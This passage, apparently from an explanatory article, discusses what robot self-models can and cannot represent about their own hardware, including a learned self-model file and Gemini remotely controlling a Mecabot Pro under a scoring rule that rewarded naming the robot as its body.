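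This also affects how a robot would interpret damage. If a memory fault changed some of the numbers in that 333-kilobyte file, the predicted silhouettes would stop matching the camera images, just as they did when the researchers bent the arm. The robot could not represent the possibility that its arm was fine and its self-model was broken. Retraining might repair the file anyway, but only if the fault hadn't also damaged the retraining program.

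The model with the outward-facing camera comes closest to being an exception, because a slow computer could add to the delays it learns. The model would represent such a delay as part of how the robot moves, without linking it to a processor.

Gemini ran on Google's servers rather than on a computer in the robot. The Mecabot sent its sensor readings over a network, and Gemini sent back its guesses. If someone had crushed the robot, Gemini would have lost its camera and wheels but none of the hardware it ran on. The most accurate description of its own body would have been something like "a program in a data centre receiving a robot's sensor readings", but the scoring rules required it to name the Mecabot Pro to get a perfect 5.
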